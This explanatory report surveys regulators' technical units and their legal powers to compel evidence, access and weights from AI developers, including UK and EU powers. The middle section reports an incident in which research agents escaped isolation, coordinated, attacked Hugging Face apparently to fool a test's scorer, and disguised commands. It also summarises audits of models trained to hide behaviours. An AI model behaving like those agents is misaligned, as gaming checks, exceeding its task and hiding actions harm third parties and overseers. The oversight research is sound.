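# Technical units inside regulators and their power to compel evidence from AI developers

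## What is a technical unit inside a regulator, and why does compulsion matter?

A technical unit is a team of engineers, data scientists or security specialists that a regulator employs to support its inquiries. A regulator is a public body with a legal duty to enforce a set of rules on companies. Examples are the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Lawyers and economists have long done most of the investigating at such bodies, and they mostly read documents such as contracts, emails and board minutes. AI developers, the companies that build AI models, produce plenty of these documents too, but their safety policies are poor evidence of how a particular model behaves. Finding that out takes people who can read code, query a database and run a test.

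A technical unit also needs access to the model. A compulsory power is a legal power to demand information or access, backed by a fine or a court order. The same body does not always have both technical expertise and compulsory powers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large technical staff but no compulsory powers. A regulator staffed only by lawyers can lawfully demand material that its staff cannot interpret. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks), has both, and its powers over those developers took effect on 2 August 2026.

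### What the unit does in an inquiry

In a hypothetical case, a regulator suspects that a chatbot has been giving teenagers dangerous advice about dieting, and the developer replies that it fixed the fault in March. A lawyer might demand "all documents concerning the safety of minors" and receive thousands of pages of policy but nothing on what changed in March. An engineer would ask which versions of the model ran between February and April, what instructions the developer gave each one, and how each scored on the developer's own tests. The engineer would also request a sample of conversations in a specified file format, with every column explained. The wording matters because a lawyer may use "the model" to mean the product, while the company may take it to mean any of a dozen successive builds and answer truthfully about the wrong one.

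The unit interprets the material the developer hands over. A 98% refusal rate on harmful requests, for example, means little unless the unit knows how many times the testers tried each request and who judged the answers. If the regulator has access to the model, the unit can test it with its own questions and compare the results with the developer's. If the regulator finds a breach, the unit advises on the remedy. An order to make a chatbot "safe" is too vague to check, so the order needs terms an inspector can enforce, such as a test, a pass mark and a date for retesting.

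Real units describe their work in similar terms. Orrick's *FTC launches Office of Technology* (2023), a law firm note, lists developing investigative techniques and helping to analyse data and documents among that office's tasks. Stephanie Nguyen, then the FTC's chief technology officer, said in an interview for PopSci's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that the work also includes taking apart companies' claims about AI products and "assessing whether it's snake oil". In the same article, Tejas Narechania of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology gave what is probably the best reason for employing such people, which is that an agency without them has to rely on the companies it is investigating for its understanding.

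### How the units arose

The FTC named the computer scientist Edward Felten its first chief technologist in 2010, and for some years a small group of technologists helped with cases as they came up. By 2023 Nguyen thought that working case by case could no longer keep pace. That February the FTC (2023) announced an Office of Technology, which its commissioners had approved 4–0. Nguyen told PopSci that the office was looking for security and software engineers, data scientists, AI experts and designers who study how people use computers, about a dozen people in all.

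The FTC presented the office as a way to catch up with enforcers elsewhere. The CMA, one of those ahead of it, had started building a data, technology and analytics unit in 2018 to help its case teams handle large datasets and to study how companies' algorithms affect consumers and competition. In April 2023 the European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. Its scientists belong to the Commission's research service and support the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, largely by examining how recommendation and moderation systems work.

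All three developed around older kinds of inquiry, into mergers, misleading advertising, privacy or social media feeds. The Commission created the AI Office, by contrast, in 2024 with AI models as its subject. When the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* surveyed the field that spring, the office had a mandate to evaluate the most advanced models but was only beginning to organise itself.

Government testing institutes date from the same period but are not regulators. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself a research organisation within government, whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models before and after release and reports its findings to developers and ministers. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee in October 2026 that it does not certify, approve or reject models, according to Infobae's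 *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). AISI does not build cases against companies. A technical unit, by contrast, investigates whether a company broke a particular rule, and its findings must withstand challenge by that company's lawyers.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in much the same position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Testing by consent is still useful. According to the same article, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Developers have their own reasons to want good testers to examine a model before its public release.

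### The parts of a deployed AI system

A chatbot or an AI agent consists of more than a model, so an investigator might demand evidence about its other parts too. When a user types a question, the developer's software places it after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or a business customer has written and the user normally never sees. These instructions may tell the model to be brief, avoid certain subjects or act as a bank's assistant. Safety filters, which are separate programs and often smaller AI models, may check the question and block it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that most commercial systems have such filters and that they are not infallible.

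If the question gets through, the model computes an answer. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training (often hundreds of billions of them), and the code that runs them. More code connects the model to other resources, such as a search engine or a customer's files. A filter may check the answer before it is sent. The company's servers usually keep logs of what came in, what went out, when, and sometimes which filter was triggered. The company largely decides how much to log and how long to keep it, unless a law or a court requires otherwise.

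Training data is the text, images and other material used to produce a model's weights. The trained model runs without this data, and nobody can recover all of it from the weights, so a regulator that wants to know what a model was trained on generally has to get the developer's records.

A version is the exact combination of these parts running at a given moment. A developer can change the system prompt, a filter and the weights in little more than a week while keeping the same product name, so two people who use the "same" chatbot a month apart may be using different systems. A complaint about an answer given in May concerns the version running then, and testing the July version could miss the fault or find one that did not exist in May.

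Nearly all of this is on the developer's machines. Someone with an ordinary account can see only inputs and outputs, and has to take the developer's word for the rest unless the developer agrees to show more or the law requires it to.

### From a favour to a court order

The weakest form of access is voluntary, and AISI's access began this way. In June 2023 the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the UK "early or priority access" to their models, as Computing's *AI giants agree to open up their models to UK government* reported. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what to show, when and on what terms, and it risks embarrassment at most if it refuses.

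An exchange of letters in December 2026 illustrates what asking can and can't achieve. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had written a report on how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and the public version had passages blacked out. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full text. Anthropic declined, saying the missing passages could help other developers move faster. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again on 4 December, this time in confidence, with a deadline of 11 December. Commons committees can formally send for papers, but Byrne did not invoke that power in his letter, and missing the deadline carries no fine.

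A regulator with a compulsory power can go further by issuing a demand that cites a statute, lists what the company must produce and sets a deadline. A company that ignores the demand or answers falsely breaks the law and risks a fine. It has to search its files, and somebody has to put their name to the answer. But a developer with billions in revenue might choose to pay the fine, or spend a year contesting it, rather than hand over its most valuable secrets.

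A court order is the strongest form of compulsion. A judge hears the company's objections and, if they fail, orders it to comply. In Britain and the United States, defying the order is contempt of court, which can bring penalties that increase daily and prison for individuals. Some regulators, including the FTC for certain demands, need a court order before a company faces serious consequences for refusing.

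Each step up in compulsion makes the consequences of refusal more serious, but it also makes the process slower and more formal. Lawyers argue over scope, and engineers who might have talked freely to a tester are told to put nothing in writing. Voluntary arrangements have sometimes let outsiders examine a model before its release, earlier than most investigators get involved, but the developer or its government can end them at any time.

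### AISI's lost access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, with relaxed safeguards and for approved organisations only. AISI did not get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote to Byrne's committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He also defended the arrangement. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him on the "trusted relationships" that still let AISI test a range of leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before release.

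Three weeks later the problem looked wider. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. By then both companies had released new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, all launched on 22 September.

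The request may explain the Mythos decision, but this is less certain than some coverage suggests. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause. According to Stan, Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and Anthropic would not comment. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that the company gave AISI no explanation.

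On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again evaluating the latest generation of models. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported White House request did not mention Google. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

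This weakness was already a concern in 2024, when Computer Weekly reported MPs' worries that AISI was failing to get some models before release despite the companies' promises. The Ada Lovelace Institute was by then arguing for statutory powers in place of voluntary access.

### What a legal power would have changed

If a British regulator had been able to demand access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would at least have had to give a legal reason for refusing, which the regulator could have contested. Anthropic would also have had more reason to comply. The White House reportedly made a request, whereas the regulator's demand would have been a legal duty backed by a fine. A developer facing both has a motive to comply with the regulator and an excuse to give the White House.

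That advantage disappears once the US government issues an order. In June 2026 it used export restrictions to cut foreign users off from two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to ITPro. If a British demand backed by a fine conflicted with such an order, the company would have to choose which country's law to break, and a company with its headquarters, staff and computers in the US would very likely obey the US.

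British law might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because regulators' powers usually cover products on offer in their own country and only US organisations could use this model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concedes that most of the leading models come from companies in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A power over products sold in Britain would have applied more clearly to a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 once British customers could buy it, but by then it would have been too late to test the model before release.

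A right of access to a model does not let a regulator block its release. Infobae reported that De Zoete acknowledged to MPs that AISI cannot prevent the release of a model it considers dangerous, and a power of access alone would not have changed that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore lists the lack of statutory access and the lack of any power to halt a release as separate gaps in UK law. Anthropic and OpenAI might accept some compulsion, since their representatives both said at the October hearing that at least some rules should be mandatory. The representatives of Google DeepMind and Meta declined to endorse the idea.

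The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims and to delay or prohibit deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. AISI would keep supplying technical evidence to ministers. Separating the two may protect the goodwill that AISI's early access has depended on, but the new regulator would then have to hire its own engineers or borrow AISI's before it could interpret anything it compelled a developer to hand over.

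## What kinds of evidence can be taken from a model, and what does each show?

A demand for evidence about an AI model can cover anything from a board paper to the model's weights, and each kind of evidence shows something different. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside testers receive into three parts: model access (what they can do with the model), model information (what the developer tells them about it) and evaluation time (how long they have). A developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week at most in 2025, although the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

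Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. A tester with black-box access sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also covers the weights and the internal states, which are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Charnock and colleagues call access between the two grey-box. A grey-box tester might see the probability the model gave each possible next word, or retrain the model on examples they choose, without having full white-box access.

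### Records the developer already holds

Minutes, emails, risk reports and interviews with staff can show who decided to release a model, what they knew and whether anyone objected. Tests of the model would not reveal any of this, so Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company. They point out that a model can cause harm without reaching the public, and that good test results mean little if the company's security is poor. But a risk report, like a safety policy, is poor evidence of how the product behaves.

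Handing over documents can expose a developer's trade secrets and, if an email admits a known fault, might lead to a lawsuit. Companies are therefore careful about what they disclose when they have a choice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. Each company could redact that information or withdraw without public notice. METR also admitted that it had sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with these companies.

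Training-data records show what the developer fed into a model and what it filtered out. An inspector could learn from them, for instance, whether a developer had removed forums that promote anorexia. Finding such text in the data would not prove that the model gives dangerous advice, and a model trained without it might still produce that advice by combining other material. Developers guard these records closely because a competitor could use them to copy their training methods. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had gone beyond the least detailed of their three levels of disclosure, which covers such things as the topics a developer excluded.

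Developers also test their own models, and the results are far more useful with the raw transcripts, the full text of each test conversation. An engineer can use these to see whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the tester set the task up badly. The least useful form of evidence is a bare assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Transcripts cover only what the developer chose to test, and some are hazardous to share because they may contain details about pathogens or working methods of getting round a safeguard.

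Usage logs are the natural place to find out how common a problem is among real users, while incident logs and customer complaints help show when the company first heard of it. Much of the harm from disclosing these records falls on users. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company holds private conversations in which adults and children discuss their mental health and relationships. A regulator that asks for "all chats" would receive a copy of those conversations.

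Past outputs can also reveal something about how a system decides, even if the regulator cannot run the system at all. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, start from a table of past cases, each with some known facts and the system's output. They give every fact a score and add the scores up to predict the output:

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

C(x) is the system's output for case x, G is the best guess of that output before any facts about the case are known, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score for fact j. F turns the total into a probability when the output is a yes or a no. During fitting, the method hides facts at random, so the remaining scores have to give a decent estimate whichever facts are available. The facts with the largest scores best predict what the system does.

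Rawal and colleagues tried the method in *Rule of Thumb* on Amazon's product rankings. The news organisation The Markup had audited these rankings earlier by training an imitation of Amazon's system and analysing the imitation. Several imitations were about equally accurate, at 69% to 72%, but gave different explanations, so Amazon could have blamed any finding on the choice of imitation. The method in *Rule of Thumb*, which needs no imitation, picked out Amazon's own brands, as The Markup had, and also products that Amazon itself sells, which the imitations had missed. It would suit an authority that receives outputs on a fixed set of data but has no right to try new inputs. Rawal and colleagues say the EU's AI Act sometimes leaves regulators in this position. However, the method scores facts by how well they predict the outputs, so a fact that merely accompanies the real cause can also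 score highly.

### What testers learn by using the model

API access lets an engineer send prompts to the model and repeat them thousands of times. A harmful answer proves that the model can produce it, but any number of harmless answers can't rule out harmful ones, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Although a developer can easily give a regulator an account, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that outsiders have used APIs to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data and train rival models on the outputs.

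Tests through a public API may measure the safety filters more than the model. Developers can switch the filters off, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. If the unfiltered version gives detailed instructions for a poison and the public version refuses, the safeguards are keeping those instructions from users, and inspectors then need to find out how easily someone could get round them. Testing the unfiltered version doesn't show what ordinary users see. That version would also be the most useful to a criminal, so developers worry that it will leak or that evaluators will misuse it.

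Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often withhold the raw text from customers. METR relied heavily on this text to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices working with about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The raw reasoning helped the investigators identify a motive: the agents seemed to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It also showed that the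 agents went ahead despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

A model's visible reasoning is text the model produces, and it may leave out whatever actually drove the answer. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had also disguised a command it was running. There was so much to read that METR had to leave much of it to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. METR used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI treated the raw reasoning as a trade secret and let METR publish no more than thirty verbatim extracts.

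### Weights, internal states and servers

An engineer who has a model's weights and the software to run them can rerun an old version after the developer has replaced it, change one thing at a time, and observe the model's internal activity. METR could do none of this with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

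Some useful experiments need only a little of this access. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining models in a restricted way on a small, fixed set of prompts and responses exposed hidden behaviours without the trigger that normally sets them off. The training examples did not have to resemble the behaviour closely. So far this has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody knows how it compares with other auditing methods.

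The weights are also the hardest thing to get from a developer, since anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it. Testers may not need a copy, because the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let them run white-box tools through an interface, or invite them to work on site. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private.

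The servers around a model keep records, such as which programs ran, what they connected to and when. Investigators can use these to establish a sequence of events without relying on the model's own account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

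METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and worked from copies that the company supplied. One was a dump of 1.2 million entries from the software store that the agents had turned into a message board. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Server records like these show little about why an agent did something, and handing them over exposes the layout of a company's defences. But some incidents leave few other traces. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so no test of its public API could have found the problem.

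### How much access does an audit need?

The case for going beyond the API goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. According to Charnock and colleagues, the paper argues that sampling outputs cannot cover the vast range of inputs, that results depend too much on the tester's technique, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues also answered the security objection by proposing the interfaces and on-site visits described above. Charnock and colleagues largely agree with the paper, but their view is not independent because Casper is one of them.

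In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and set teams to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and training data succeeded and the team limited to the API did not. This is good evidence for deeper access in general, but weak evidence for access to the weights in particular, because the successful team also had the training data.

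*AuditBench*, a later study by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), got its best results without looking inside the models. It tested 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58%. It had a second AI write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal states did worse. They helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

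Casper and colleagues' central claim still holds, because even the best black-box tool missed the planted behaviour in about two runs out of five. But the results undermine the assumption that access to a model's internals is enough to solve the problem. How far they undermine it is hard to tell, because the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use what the tools gave it. Skilled engineers might get more out of the same internal data. The best-performing technique also requires more access than an ordinary chat account provides, so a regulator would still have to ask the developer for that access.

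Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much one auditing resource can make up for another. On three tasks, they simultaneously varied how deep into a model an auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, the small neural network that does the auditing.

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data. For each classifier, the probe estimated the gap between its average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since anyone who sees enough of a classifier's outputs can calculate the two averages and the gap between them.

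Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by returning the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random faked answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Seeing each classifier's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05.

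The remaining task was the closest to a real inquiry. The probe had to spot lies told by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and further layers added almost nothing. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 scored by an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. More transcripts could therefore make up for most of the missing access, and for all of it with one of the four models, Mistral. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

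These scores fell sharply when the models told kinds of lies that the probe had not been trained on. The average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 with full access and the most data, and for one kind of lie the probe did no better than guessing. More transcripts often lowered the scores, probably because the probe had learned the quirks of its training examples. A regulator will seldom know in advance what kind of deception it is looking for, so 0.67 seems a better guide to what a lie detector could do in an inquiry. The study is also of little use for estimating a regulator's computing budget, because "computing" in it refers to a probe of at most 200,000 parameters, whereas METR needed many AI agents just to read its transcripts.

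Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical about such trades. They accept that better information or deeper access can partly offset a short deadline, but argue that different kinds of access are not substitutes, since a black-box tester may miss a backdoor even with the full training dataset. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because extra queries help when the tester is measuring a property of the outputs, such as a fairness gap, but help much less when a fault appears only after a trigger nobody has thought to try. A regulator should therefore decide what it wants to find out before it decides how much access to demand.

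Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluations. Black-box access with basic information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a model markedly more capable than the last one, and they think developers could provide this now. They reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. At all three levels, testers would have at least 20 working days, because with less time they can do little with the extra access.

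### An example: harmful advice to minors

Testing can establish whether a chatbot gives minors harmful advice. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The group and CNN later tested ten chatbots using teen-style accounts, and Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) reports that eight of them gave detailed help with planning violence more than half the time.

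The regulator's engineers would want to run their own tests through the consumer app as well as the API, since the app may have its own instructions and age settings. They should also hold long conversations with the chatbot. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* describes chatbots that responded well to a blunt "I want to die" but lost track of the context as a conversation went on. One recommended products to a teenager who wanted to cover self-harm scars for swimming practice.

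None of this evidence shows how often conversations with real teenagers go wrong. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) explains that the ChatGPT test used 20 fixed prompts for each of three invented teenagers, so "more than half" describes only those prompts. To measure the rate among real teenagers, the regulator needs usage logs. It could have the developer draw a random sample of minors' conversations from a particular month, remove the names and let trained reviewers judge the answers. The sample has to be large, because if one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a sample of 1,000 will most likely contain none. The developer may also not know which users are minors, and the count will miss a 14-year-old who claimed to be 18.

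Documents and complaint records can show whether the company knew of a problem. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the help centre that a chatbot had said "You better throw yourself off the bridge", according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. If genuine, the email proves that a warning reached the help centre. Showing that anyone with authority read it would require the help centre's records and any later messages between staff. The lawsuit also quotes chats in which a bot encouraged starvation or self-harm. It is unclear how those chats came about, but the developer's logs could show this.

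Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Dated test results and the accompanying emails would be the obvious evidence for or against that allegation. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed material of this sort, including records on minors, deep learning models and internal policies, as Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* reports.

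Finding out why a model gives harmful advice is harder. OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that the states' allegations may concern events before then. An engineer would therefore need the earlier version, with its system prompt and filters, and could replay the harmful conversations while changing one part at a time. If the advice stops when the engineer turns a filter back on, the fault probably lies in how the company set the filter. If the advice continues whatever the engineer changes around the model, it probably comes from the training, and the regulator needs the training records and perhaps permission to retrain a copy.

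*Rule of Thumb* could narrow the search for a cause by showing whether, for example, the length of a conversation predicts a harmful answer, although such a link would not prove the cause. Even with all its transcripts, METR did not try to explain how the behaviour of OpenAI's agents had arisen in training, because its agreement with the company excluded that question. A regulator may be able to prove a breach without knowing the cause, but it will have trouble telling the developer what to fix.

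## What can the EU AI Office demand by law?

The EU AI Office can demand most of these kinds of evidence, including a model's weights, from any developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Its powers come from Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as amended in July 2026. Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models, and it must give this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers.

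Every developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider" in the Act) must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A developer whose model has systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to an online guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Developers of free and open-source models have lighter duties unless the model has systemic risk.

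The Act applies only to models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Claude Mythos 5.1, which only US organisations could use, therefore seems to fall outside the Act, as does the unreleased OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

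### How an inquiry starts

The AI Office monitors developers and can open an inquiry on its own initiative. Under Article 89, a company that builds its product on another developer's model can also lodge a complaint. Such a company may know the model well, but its business may depend on keeping access to it. Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) to keep complainants' names confidential by default, in case the developer cut them off or charged them more. The Commission's final rules contain no explicit protection of this kind.

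Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel send an alert to the AI Office. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission recruited to advise the office, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. It can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, which governs the panel, a simple majority of the members must agree, so a full panel needs 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before acting. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can gain time by asking the panel for more information.

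An alert can lead to an evaluation, but the AI Office may also close it without acting. The panel cannot compel evidence. If it wants information from a developer, a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the panel member in charge of the task and two helpers may see the answer, so a majority may have to vote on an alert when only those three members have read its best evidence.

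### Requests for documents and answers

Under Article 91, the Commission can send a developer a request for information (RFI). It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires the developer to keep, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. The additional information could include raw test transcripts or the dates when the developer changed its filters, if the Commission can connect them to a duty in the Act. The RFI must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline.

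Before sending an RFI, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer under the Act. This would help it find out what the developer calls its model versions and which test records exist.

Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A developer must therefore answer even an ordinary letter sent under Article 91. Some other EU laws let a company decline a simple request and require an answer only when the request is made by formal decision.

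Article 91 requires an RFI to warn of fines for bad answers but not of fines for not answering, whereas the article on evaluations does require a warning about refusing access. A developer that ignored an RFI might argue that it had received no warning. This defence looks weak because the Act contains both the duty to answer and the fine, and the Commission can avoid the argument by adding a warning to its RFIs.

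### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The Office can check whether a developer complies with the Act if the developer's answers to its requests for information are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, but only in models classed as having systemic risk.

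The AI Office must send a request for information before it can evaluate a model to check compliance. Evaluations on the ground of systemic risk have no such condition, so the AI Office could go straight to evaluating one of the most capable models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an article for Lawfare, describes the powers as escalating in sequence, which fits only compliance checks. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the detailed rules to make access to a model a last resort, but the final rules do not.

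The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue at this stage about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. If the Commission still wants access, it must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing.

### What access can include

The Act mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

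To demand access to a model, the Commission must issue a formal decision that specifies the tools, components, conditions and time limit. Besides an API and source code, it can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. An engineer could then alter the model's internal numbers partway through an answer and observe the effect. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

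The Implementing Regulation guards fairly well against access that is too limited to be useful. The decision may set minimum speeds and volumes, and the developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Without these rules, a developer could provide an account that accepted only one prompt a minute and claim to have complied.

The Commission had published a draft in March 2026 and invited comments. CCIA Europe called the access it allowed unlimited and disproportionate, and objected most to the reference to employees. PPC Land (2026), a news site, reported that the business association AI & Partners wanted to replace that reference with access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The Commission kept the reference and the list, and the final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".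 Developers can cite this wording to dispute a request, though it does not exempt them from giving access. For example, a developer can argue that a test of its chatbot's refusals does not need the weights, and the Commission will have to respond.

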